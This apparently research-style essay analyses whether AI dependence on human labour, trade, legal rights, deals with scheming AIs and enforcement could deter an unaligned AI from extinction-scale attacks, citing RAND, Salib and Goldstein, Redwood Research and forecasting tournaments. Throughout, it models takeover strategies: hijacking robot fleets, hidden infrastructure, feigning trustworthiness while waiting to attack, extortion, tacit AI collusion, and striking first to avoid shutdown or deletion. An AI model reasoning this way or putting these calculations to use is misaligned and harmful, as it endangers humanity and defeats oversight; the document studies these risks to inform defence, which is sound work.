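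In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) expect progress in robotics to come from models trained on text, images and other data that let one robot attempt many kinds of task. They say many problems remain, but think a generally capable robot controlled by AGI could plausibly appear in the near future. They also cite a 2024 assessment by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade looks increasingly feasible. Neither judgment gives a date for machine self-sufficiency, which requires mines, chemical plants and chip factories as well as capable robots.

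They worry most that somebody could take over robots already in use. They warn that a single software update might be enough to make millions of these robots serve an enemy. This matters for a small holder, which could never afford a large robot workforce but might be able to hijack one. Its dependence on people would then shrink as fast as other people bought robots, regardless of how many it owned.

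Automation could also make people dependent on the machines. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots take over most repair work, there may be too few trained people when a disaster strikes and nobody trusts the robots. A company that replaces its maintenance crews to save money unintentionally gives up some of humanity's protection. That protection is hard to restore if the crews retire and nobody trains successors.

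*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would need robots to build more robots until their economy was comparable in size to the world economy. It says that chip factories would be the main difficulty and that the whole process might take around a year. Growing from 1% of the world economy to 100% in a year would mean doubling about every 55 days, while the world economy takes 20 years or more to double at recent growth rates. If the robot economy instead doubled every two years, the same growth would take about 13 years.

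An AI whose only goal was to keep itself running could run on much less than a copy of the world economy. But it would still need at least one complete supply chain from raw materials to working chips, and modern industry has no small version of one. If an AI could invent a simpler kind of computer, current chip factories would be a poor guide to how long it would depend on people, but nobody has shown that such a computer is possible.

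The essay also acknowledges that an economy of this size would be hard to hide. It suggests that the AI would build underground, where it couldn't use sunlight for energy. A secret project would therefore need another large source of power, and large energy projects tend to attract attention. An AI with public approval wouldn't have to hide, so it could build robot factories as an ordinary business and wait.

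### Full dependence, partial dependence and self-sufficiency

The strength of the argument changes as machines take over more of the work, and it helps to divide the change into three periods.

During the period of full dependence, an AI needs the whole industrial economy and most of the people in it. An attack that removed the workforce would leave it without reliable power within weeks or months. Given the abilities of today's robots, the world still appears to be in this period. An AI that understood its situation and wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason not to kill everyone.

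Under partial dependence, robots do much of the work, and a small number of surviving or loyal people can do the rest. By a rough calculation, a data centre using 100 megawatts would need about 80 people to supply its power, plus perhaps a hundred more to look after the building and its computers. The figure of 80 is based on the United States, where about 400,000 people work in generating and delivering electricity and average use is roughly 480 gigawatts, or less than one worker per megawatt.

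This leaves out the people who extract fuel, make spare parts, grow food and treat the sick. It also assumes that a small group can be as productive as a national industry that has specialists for every fault. Even so, several hundred skilled people with good tools and stored parts might keep one site running for years. Some might believe in the AI's cause, some might not know who they were working for, and others might work for anyone who could offer food and electricity after a disaster.

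AI Impacts considers the objection that an AI could enslave people with the right skills or persuade them to help. It replies that these people live all over the world, so winning over all of them would be much harder than winning over a selected few. This reply is convincing for chip production, since TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people and relies on machines and materials from other companies in several countries. It is less convincing for powering and maintaining a single site, where a selected few might be enough.

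An AI in this position would have ageing hardware and limited time to replace it. If it ran all its processors and lost 9% a year, about a quarter would still work after 15 years. It might use that time to develop the robots and factories it lacked. So partial dependence makes an attack risky but not suicidal, and an AI might judge the risk worth taking long before it could do everything for itself.

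Once an AI could maintain its machines without people, the death of every human worker would no longer stop them, though the AI would lose trade, knowledge and whatever else it valued in people. An attack on the biosphere would then harm people and leave the machines running. People would have to rely on other protections, including the threat of attacking the AI's infrastructure.

Nobody is likely to know exactly when one period ends and the next begins. Robots might replace electricians years before they could replace the technicians who service chip-making equipment. An AI that controlled a power station and a warehouse of spare parts could become only partly dependent on people while its rivals still needed the public grid. An AI could be sure it was self-sufficient only by trying to survive without people, so it might overestimate its abilities and attack too early, which would still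 harm people.

### Whether dependence would hold an AI back

The earlier model of stake and exposure can include the chance that the AI keeps running afterwards. Let v be the probability that it can sustain itself after a successful attack, and assume that it gains nothing if it can't. Attack then pays when

p(1 − d)v > s,

where p is the chance of success, d the share of the prize that the attack destroys and s the AI's share in peace. Take a small holder with 1% of the world's resources, a one-in-five chance of success and 10% damage. The left side is 0.18v, so the AI gains on average if v is above about 6%. An AI that already held half the world, with a 90% chance of success and the same damage, would need v to be above about 62%.

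Dependence therefore restrains a powerful AI strongly, but a small holder much less. AI Impacts argues that killing everyone without first securing a supply chain would be an unacceptable gamble with the AI's future. That is plausible for an AI with a great deal to lose. A risk-neutral small holder might accept a more than even chance of breaking down, just as it might accept poor odds of winning. Full dependence would still restrain it if v were close to zero, so it matters a great deal whether a handful of helpers or a few robots could keep it running.

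A short-sighted AI would care even less. Suppose its machines would run for five years after the attack and then stop for good. If the AI discounts each year by a factor γ, as in Saklakov's model, the first five years provide 1 − γ⁵ of the value of running forever. That is about 5% when γ is 0.99 and 41% when it is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, it is 97%, so the AI would consider a breakdown after five years trivial.

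AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to seize power. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI would kill people to settle distant stars, but it doesn't cover an AI that expects to be switched off next week and would rather run for another five years. The group concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar. Its argument shows that a far-sighted AI should avoid the attack, but it doesn't apply to AIs that don't care whether they survive or have misunderstood how much they depend on people.

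An AI could also threaten an attack without carrying it out. If the attack would certainly destroy an AI that wanted to survive, people would have good reason to think it was bluffing. Dependence therefore weakens extortion during the first period, unless the AI could commit itself in advance or people couldn't tell how dependent it was. A threat of limited harm is more believable, because an AI whose machines and workers are in one region could survive a disaster in another. The AI could also demand the things it lacked, such as robots, power stations or control of a chip factory. Giving in would then help it reach the point where it could carry out an attack and survive.

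The simplest reply is that an AI could wait until it had enough robots, as the one in *AI 2027* does. A patient AI would lose little by waiting if people were building the robots anyway. An unaligned AI that was waiting might look the same as a trustworthy one, since both would keep the power on and help to improve the robots.

If the AI waits, people might find and disable it before it attacks. Suppose again that an attack has a one-in-five chance of success and would do 10% damage. The AI has a 20% chance of sustaining itself if it attacks now and a 90% chance if it attacks in five years. Attacking now yields 3.6% of the world's resources on average. Attacking later yields 16.2%, multiplied by the chance that the AI is not disabled in the meantime. With a 10% risk of discovery each year, that comes to about 9.6%, so the AI should wait. If the yearly risk is above about 26%, it should attack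 now.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that dependence gives people time without determining how the AI will use it. A better search might catch the AI while it still needs people, or it might provoke an early attack that is more likely to ruin both sides. While the AI depends fully on people and v is near zero, an early attack would be pointless for any AI that wanted to survive. The first period is therefore the safest time to search for hidden AIs, and searching becomes more dangerous as robots improve.

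So machines' dependence on people provides a delay rather than permanent protection, and people have some control over how long it lasts. Vermeer and colleagues recommend that manufacturers make robots specialised instead of generally capable, and that governments require minimum levels of security and ban the riskiest combinations of abilities. An AI would find it harder to build a self-sufficient workforce from robots that could each do only one job. But Vermeer and colleagues warn that few if any broad restrictions could be imposed without risking economic competitiveness. A country that kept human repair crews and limited its robots would pay for a benefit that the whole world shared, while its competitors saved the money.

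## The view that trade, agreements and enforcement can keep the peace

An AI that no longer needed human repair crews might still have good reasons to leave people alone. It might earn more by trading with them than by robbing them, especially if the law protected its earnings. It might also expect the majority to stop it. None of these reasons requires the AI to be vulnerable to the same disasters as people.

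### Growing rich within the law

An AI with valuable skills could grow rich legally by selling its work and investing the proceeds. In the earlier model of stake and exposure, an AI that holds 1% of the world's resources gains from an attack that does 10% damage if the chance of success is above 1.1%. If it also expects future trade with people to be worth another 5% of the world's resources, and would lose that income by attacking, the threshold rises to about 6.7%.

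Property rules would protect an AI as well as people. More capable AIs will probably come after it, and if the strong are allowed to take from the weak, those AIs could take from it too. Human societies don't confiscate the savings of people over 80, even though they could hardly resist. One reason is that everyone else would worry about losing their own savings next. An AI that expected to become obsolete might defend people's property for the same reason.

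Shared property rules would protect people from AIs only if robbing people would weaken those rules in general, and history suggests it might not. Slaveholders in the American South securely owned land and money, while the law denied enslaved people any property. AIs could likewise respect one another's property but not people's.

A larger difficulty is that trade restrains an AI only while people have something it wants and can't simply take. *But why would the AI kill us?* compares people with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn the matter in their bodies into a better trading partner. It adds that people who had built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might build another, so the first would have a reason to remove them even if it wanted nothing they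 owned.

Christiano replied in a comment under that essay that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would gain it only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very slight wish to keep them alive could be enough to save them. But he also thought that a weak AI might make threats and carry them out to force people to back down, or might find killing people easier than making sure they were harmless. A weak AI is closer to the position of a small holder, which might give up a great deal by sparing people because they own 99% of what it could take.

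Trade would also change how much the AI owned. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If the AI's share of resources grew from 1% to 10% through lawful business, it would have more to lose by attacking, but also ten times as much to spend on preparing an attack.

### Contracts between people and AIs

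Under current law, an AI can't own its earnings or enforce a bargain. It is the property of a company, which may delete or reprogram it at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this law makes violence more likely, because a company has a strong reason to replace an AI that pursues its own goals, and an AI that understands this has a strong reason to act first.

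The model is a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means disabling people permanently. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

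In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

The obvious legal remedies don't work well. The two sides could sign a contract not to attack, but after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody to sue. Criminal penalties would add little deterrence, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear.

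A right not to be deleted would help only under some assumptions. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, people keep exploiting the AI but treat it better, so it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from rebelling, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AI alone. But if an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement exists, because people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 and would be left with less than 3,000.

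The authors therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. In the model, each side gains 3 points from every completed trade, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

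| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace and war are now each stable if both sides expect them. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, the limit is about 83%. This is an improvement on the first table, where peace was not the better choice even for a side that completely trusted the other.

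Impatience is a more serious problem than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth only γ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.999 that comes to 3,000, which is less than the attack is worth. Trade is worth more only if γ is above 0.9994. Frequent trading would help, because impatience depends on time, not the number of trades. An AI that traded a thousand times a year would need to value next year's rewards at only about 55% of this year's.

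The result also depends on neither side knowing when trade will end. If both knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack then. Each side would foresee this and attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first trade. An AI that knew when it would stop needing people would therefore be a dangerous partner. The model also fixes the reward for attacking at 5,000, however rich the two sides become, whereas a real AI might prefer to let trade enrich the world first and then seize it.

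### What people would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein think human labour could remain valuable even to an AI that was better at every job. Imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. Repairing a server with a robot would use ten hours of chip time. A person will do the repair in return for a medical formula that the AI can work out using two hours. The AI should hire the person, even if the robot does better work. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it also explains why rich countries buy goods they could make more efficiently themselves.

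The argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI short of energy, which would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. Asymmetric vulnerability makes this problem worse, because a human employer needs breathable air and working farms anyway, but for a machine they may be only part of the cost of keeping workers.

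Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to the case for trade. One review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But people who trade with each other can usually hurt each other, so these findings are weak evidence of what trade would do if only one side were vulnerable.

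A historical example in the same article is less encouraging. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, seized their property and used it to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Portugal lost trade, but the Inquisition kept what it seized. An AI with small holdings might likewise keep what it won by attacking, while other AIs suffered most of the loss of trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out this possibility because they treat all AIs as a single player.

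An ability to harm people also changes the terms of trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that if people could freely destroy AIs, people's offers would resemble threats. The same is true of offers from an AI that could release a plague. Suppose a trade creates 4 points of value, which the two sides would normally split evenly. If the AI can threaten 1 point of harm without losing anything itself, Nash's formula gives the AI 2.5 points and people 1.5. If it can threaten 6 points of harm, it gets 5 and people get −1, which leaves them worse off than if there were no trade and no threat. Both sides still do better by agreeing than they would if the AI carried out the threat.

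### Promises when power is shifting

A bargain that suits both sides today may not suit a side that later grows stronger. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon explained how this can lead a declining power to fight early. Its rising rival would be willing to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing would hold the rival to that promise once it was strong.

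Suppose a war between people and an AI would destroy half of the resources the winner took. People would have a 90% chance of winning today, so they could expect 45% of the world's resources from fighting. In ten years the AI would have a 70% chance of winning and could expect 35%. It would then keep any agreement that gave it more than 35%, so people could hold on to almost 65%. That is more than they could expect from fighting today, so they have no reason to start a war now.

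Now suppose that by then the AI will be able to attack in a way that harms people but destroys only 10% of what it wants. Fighting would be worth 63% to it, so people could expect to keep at most 37%, which is less than the 45% they would get from fighting today. If the AI could bind itself to leave people 60%, it would avoid a war it would probably lose, and people would be better off too, but the war happens because it has no way to make that promise believable.

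Many small contracts would reduce this problem, since neither side would have to trust the other with everything at once, but they can't remove it if the balance of power shifts quickly. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves. They would also withhold broad privacy rights, because an AI could use privacy to hide new capabilities. These limits seem sensible, but the AIs that most need limiting would have the strongest reasons to evade them.

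### Whether one AI would side with people

People would be in a much better position if unaligned AIs didn't act together. In the comments under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Finnveden predicted that unaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate and divide the resources among themselves if no aligned one existed. A commenter called GideonF was less sure, because one AI might gain more by helping people defeat two others in return for, say, 80% of the resources in the reachable universe than by splitting them three ways with the other AIs.

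Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought any such deal would be a fake. He argued that people can't enforce an agreement with a superintelligence or check that it means to comply, so it would betray them once they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to verify the deal, he thought, it would supply ones that didn't really work. Even a mathematical proof might exploit bugs in the software that checked it or in people's understanding of what it proved.

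The colonial wars in North America support both sides of this argument. Britain and France fought each other instead of uniting against Native Americans, and each found allies among them. But those alliances did not stop Native Americans from losing their land later.

Ruthenis's objection is strongest when people have to trust an AI much more capable than any they control. In Christiano's 1% setting, people would have aligned AIs to examine the deal. They could also ask for help that they could check. For example, if an informant revealed which computers a hidden AI was using, people could inspect them. Davidson suggested that there might be strong evidence of a plot in a form people could understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control. Finnveden thought people would probably be unable to judge such disputes once AIs became capable enough.

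They also disagreed about who could make the more believable offer. Davidson thought people had an advantage, because they could use courts and laws that they intended to keep. AIs plotting a takeover would be planning to break the law, so they would have less reason to believe one another's promises. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. Finnveden expected the AIs to make sure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they didn't have to rely on promises. He also thought people probably wouldn't offer the AIs a large share of future resources, even if this would prevent a takeover.

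How much people would have to offer depends on what the AI wants. Suppose three AIs are planning an attack with a 10% chance of success, after which each would get a third of the world. One considers informing on the others, but it thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their promise to reward it. If it would get nothing when the attack fails or people break their promise, joining the plot would give it about 3.3% of the world on average, so people must offer more than 6.7%. If the AI values resources by their square root, about 1.3% is enough. Davidson made the same point in general terms, and added that a few people could make a modest payment without the agreement of all humanity.

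AIs might not need to communicate to conspire against people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would each work out that they would all gain by conspiring, predict that the others had reached the same conclusion, and act accordingly. If so, keeping AIs from exchanging messages would not be enough to prevent a conspiracy. But each AI would also have to predict that none of the others had accepted a better offer from people, and that is harder to predict if people make such offers often.

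Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them, explored offers of this kind in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A schemer is an AI that hides its real goals, and an early one is still too weak to take over. People might pay it to admit that it is unaligned or to help guard against stronger AIs. Redwood expects many such AIs either to care mainly about themselves or to be unsure what they would want after further thought. Redwood thinks the unsure ones would also not know whether other AIs shared their goals. A commenter objected that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still expect unaligned AIs to end up wanting similar things.

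If people kept control and grew very rich, generous payment would cost them little, and many of those who made the promise might still be alive to keep it. Convincing the AI would be harder, because developers often test AIs with invented situations and it could mistake a real offer for another test. Developers could make their offers more believable by paying for small services first and never making false offers. An AI would probably trust a public record of payments more than a solemn promise.

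### Stopping a minority

People can't threaten a machine with a plague, but Christiano pointed out that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying its strategy. People can outlaw preparations for a biosphere-scale attack and look for anyone making them. If people spent just over 1% of their resources on this, they would match everything the minority owned.

Kokotajlo made a similar point when he questioned Buterin's preference for protecting people over hunting attackers. He wrote that society deals with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thought the world might be able to tolerate some unaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones were aligned. This is roughly Christiano's 1% setting, where enforcement looks most promising.

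But a murder investigation usually begins after somebody has died. People would need to find a biosphere-scale attacker before it acted, since they might be unable to punish it afterwards.

The earlier example of an attack with a one-in-five chance of success and 10% damage is worth 18% on average to an AI that owns 1%. If the AI would lose everything when discovered, people would need roughly a 94% chance of finding the attack in time to make the attempt worse for the AI, on average, than not attacking. For preparations that take two years, this means a chance of about 11% every month. Enforcement can be less reliable if the attack is less likely to succeed. If better protection cut the attack's chance of success to 5%, the required chance of discovery would fall to about 78%, or about 6% every month.

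Giving AIs legal rights could make the search for hidden ones easier. An AI that wants a court to enforce its contracts has to identify itself, and other AIs that profit from lawful trade have a reason to report one that threatens it. If the law provides only for an AI's deletion, the AI has a strong reason to hide. Trade won't persuade every AI to come forward, but each one that does leaves fewer to find.

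Enforcement would have to reach every country where an AI could hide. Kokotajlo said he wanted international coordination to govern AGI. Noah Weinberger, a commenter with a background in political science, doubted that a treaty with real powers was likely, because the United States and China are racing to build AGI and both have vetoes on the United Nations Security Council. States could still share warnings or police their own companies without a binding treaty, but a small holder could look for the country that did this worst.

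Even after finding the AI, people might hesitate to move against it. Suppose a raid has a 95% chance of disabling it, but a failed raid would provoke an attack in which people lost half of their 99% share. They would lose about 2.5 points on average by raiding, so giving the AI 2 points to behave would look better, and would triple its share. If protection reduced the loss from half to a tenth, people would lose only about 0.5 points on average by raiding, and the raid would be the better choice.

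## How much of humanity a biosphere-scale attack could kill

Whether people should raid a hidden AI or pay it off depends on how much harm it could do if the raid failed. Writers on asymmetric vulnerability disagree about which to do, partly because they assume very different amounts of harm.

### Extinction, collapse and surrender

Extinction means that nobody survives, or that too few people survive to keep the species going. Society collapses when the survivors, who might still number in the billions, can no longer run power grids, food supplies, governments and armies. Governments might surrender after far smaller losses, or even before anyone had died if they believed that a great many people soon would.

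An attacker trying to extort governments needs to do only enough harm to make them give in. An AI planning a hidden first strike needs to bring society close to collapse, because organised survivors could hunt it down and destroy its machines. It needs to kill everyone only if scattered survivors would still endanger it, or if it wants people gone for some other reason.

Objections to the argument also depend on different levels of harm. Buterin's defences could prevent a sudden takeover by preventing collapse, even if millions of people died, but they would have to keep the possible death toll much lower to take away an extorter's leverage. The argument that machines depend on people works best against enormous attacks, since an AI would lose its workforce if society collapsed. An attack that killed one person in a hundred might leave the power stations staffed, so the AI could carry it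 out with much less risk to its own hardware. People deciding whether to enforce the law against an AI might also hesitate if they faced losses well short of collapse.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.92 billion | The deaths would roughly equal those of the Second World War |
| 50% | 4 billion | World population in the mid-1970s |
| 90% | 800 million | World population in the mid-1700s |
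| 99% | 80 million | Slightly fewer people than live in Germany |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The population of one fairly large city |

These comparisons understate how hard the heavier losses would be to survive. In the 1700s most people grew food without engines or factory-made fertiliser, and few people alive today know how to do that. Hunger could therefore keep killing people long after the attack ended.

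### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and a global catastrophe that left survivors didn't count as extinction.

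They began with nuclear war and concluded that even an AI that somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely fail to kill everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

A nuclear war could still cause a collapse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on possible causes, cites one team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Another team expects a less severe outcome because it thinks much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Neither outcome is close to extinction, but either might be enough for an attacker that only wanted to stop people from interfering with it.

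RAND's team did consider disease a plausible extinction threat. To show how hard it would be to kill everyone, Vermeer describes a disease that kills 99.99% of people. About 800,000 out of 8 billion would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The survivors would be thinly spread, though. A city of a million would have about 100, and most villages would have none.

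The calculation also assumes that the disease reaches everyone. If 5% of people avoided infection, 400 million would survive however deadly the disease was. The team thought a death rate close to 100% was probably possible, and that the main obstacle would be communities cutting themselves off once they understood what was happening.

The third scenario was a change to the climate. In the team's view, speeding up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. A deliberate attack on the atmosphere could in principle leave nowhere fit to live, but the AI would have to control a vast industrial effort and hide it from international monitors.

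Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but might be possible. The hypothesis holds largely because of the word "conclusively", since the team found two routes to extinction that it could not rule out. Checking three scenarios could not have proved the hypothesis, because a capable AI might find a fourth.

The team also lists four things the AI would need to succeed. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people afterwards. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

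RAND's study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but very weak evidence that governments could safely refuse a demand, because an extorter does not need to seek extinction or be able to outlast humanity.

### Killing people after taking control

Critics of the study objected that an AI could take power first and kill everyone later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule, because a show of strength usually makes further resistance look pointless, and an AI could gain control in the same way. Once its control was lasting, it could kill people slowly, by any means, with nobody able to interfere. If so, the difficulty of killing everyone in one attack is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

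The critics' example is the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed about one in 10,000 Dutch people, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. But the Germans had invaded four days earlier and were already winning, and they had threatened to bomb Utrecht next. During the Blitz, German bombing killed close to one in 1,000 people in Britain, and Britain did not surrender. The Soviet Union lost more than a tenth of its population in the war and went on fighting. A death toll alone is evidently a poor guide to whether a government will surrender. The decision also depends on whether the government thinks it can still win and whether it believes surrender would stop the killing.

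RAND's defenders can fairly reply that the team set out to learn which tools could kill everyone, and that the critics asked a different question, how an AI might gain power. The objection also assumes the point in dispute when it is applied to an AI with 1% of the world's resources. Such an AI doesn't have lasting control, and its attack would have to win that control before the AI could do anything at leisure.

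Both sides nevertheless describe a long campaign, because Vermeer's team also expected that an AI would have to take further action after society began to collapse. They differ over who would still be resisting by then. Control does make killing easier. Governments have murdered large parts of their own populations with simple weapons, but they relied on many thousands of willing helpers. An AI would need to recruit such people or replace them with machines.

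An AI in full control might also not want to kill the survivors. They would no longer threaten it, so Christiano's guess that a powerful AI could spare people with almost no sacrifice applies here. One AI safety researcher estimates that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, but puts the chance of extinction over the following 300 years at only 25%. These are personal guesses that depend on what the AI wants, which RAND deliberately left out.

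### What past epidemics show

According to the studies that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. Governments stayed in power and the economy recovered. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in about five years. Kings still collected taxes afterwards, and England and France were back at war within a decade.

Medieval Europe may have withstood such losses because most households grew food. When half the farmers in a village died, there were also half as many people to feed. In a modern city nearly everyone depends on strangers for water, power and food, and workers may stay at home out of fear long before half of them are dead. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a scenario by Gopal and colleagues in which a pandemic brings down food, water, power and policing together. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths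 would cause such a collapse, because no industrial society has gone through one.

The Americas after 1492 are the closest historical case to asymmetric vulnerability. By one estimate, diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous population over about a century, with war, forced labour and hunger contributing. European adults had often survived these diseases in childhood, so outbreaks harmed indigenous people far more. In 1520 an epidemic killed the Aztec emperor and many of his people. The next year Hernán Cortés took the capital with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and a very large army of local allies.

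That case partly supports the fear that a small party could overthrow a large one. The Spanish didn't have to kill everybody or even control the disease. But they would probably have failed without their allies, who were as exposed to the disease as the Aztecs. An AI without its own army would likewise need a lot of human help to exploit the confusion after an attack.

The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from the Covid pandemic in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Governments closed schools, borders and businesses to prevent more deaths, which shows that they will accept huge disruption to avoid a death toll far short of collapse. But they kept control of the restrictions and could end them, so their response isn't evidence that they would hand over power to an extorter.

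A rough calculation shows why an extorter might at least be tempted to threaten such an attack. Killing 1% of humanity would mean 80 million deaths. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they evaluate safety rules. At only a tenth of that figure, the loss would be about $104 trillion, close to a year of world output. By this measure, a threat to 1% of lives would give an extorter far more leverage than a threat to 1% of property.

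History is less useful for judging the risk of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008. Another estimate, based on how long humans and their ancestors have survived, puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural hazards below one in 870,000. But people could never find human extinction in their own past, because nobody would be left to record it.

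The historical record shows that disease can kill most of an unprepared population, at least alongside conquest. It sets no upper limit on what an attacker could do, because none of these events was a deliberate attack. An intelligent attacker might also seek out communities that had escaped the disease and sabotage work on a treatment. But the record may also make attackers look more capable than they are, because deliberate attacks, unlike natural outbreaks, need laboratories and helpers.

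### From a disaster to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they lose any real influence over the future and any way to regain it. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without a disaster, while people remained alive and prosperous.

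Their definition of collapse is stricter than an attacker needs. A society that could rebuild in a hundred years would avoid irreversible collapse, but it couldn't stop an AI from seizing power the month after the attack.

They argue that for a catastrophe to end in extinction, a dangerous process must have effects in the real world, those effects must spread widely, and efforts to stop them must fail. The result must then be a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and people must fail to preserve or recover what they need to survive. Each step requires its own evidence. Proving that an AI could cause a terrible epidemic, for example, does not prove that no community would survive it.

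Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability, and they warn against using one formula for every kind of AI risk. Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives very different totals depending on the estimates. Six steps with a 50% chance each give a total under 2%, while six with an 80% chance each give about 26%.

Another reason for caution about multiplying these figures is that it assumes success at one step makes success at the next no more likely. An AI clever enough to defeat the authorities would probably also be good at frustrating recovery, and a patient one might not begin until it expected the later steps to work. The chance of extinction once an attack had started could then be much higher than the product. On the other hand, people would learn what to prepare for from an attack that went wrong at any stage.

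This kind of analysis is useful because it exposes missing arguments. Someone who moves from "AI could design a dangerous disease" to "AI could kill everyone" has skipped most of the steps, including how the disease would reach the isolated communities that troubled RAND's team. The analysis can't show how hard a superhuman planner would find each step.

### What forecasters expect

The largest effort to forecast these outcomes was the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median answers on global catastrophe and extinction. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a different panel about smaller AI disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks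 from AI* gives the results.

| Outcome | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 (2026 survey) | 62% | 70% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause, by 2100 (XPT) | 20% | 9% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, from any cause, by 2100 (XPT) | 6% | 1% |

The tournament's experts and superforecasters largely agreed about small disasters and disagreed most about extinction, which the experts rated six times as likely. Both groups thought most catastrophes would stop short of extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the experts expected about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about 11%. These percentages are rough, because medians from different questions don't combine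 exactly.

The tournament counted a disaster as extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive out of 8 billion, or fewer than one in 1.6 million. Vermeer's disease, which kills 99.99% of people, would leave 800,000 survivors, 160 times that threshold. An AI that had killed 99.99% of people would still have little left to fear from governments.

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or extinction. These forecasts may understate the danger from disease, because a plague released by an unaligned AI might be counted as an AI risk. Specialists who have looked only at engineered disease also disagree. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one judgment that it is extremely unlikely to cause extinction and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in 30 over the coming century.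 Critics consider Ord's figure too high, and Ord says he intends his numbers to show only the right order of magnitude.

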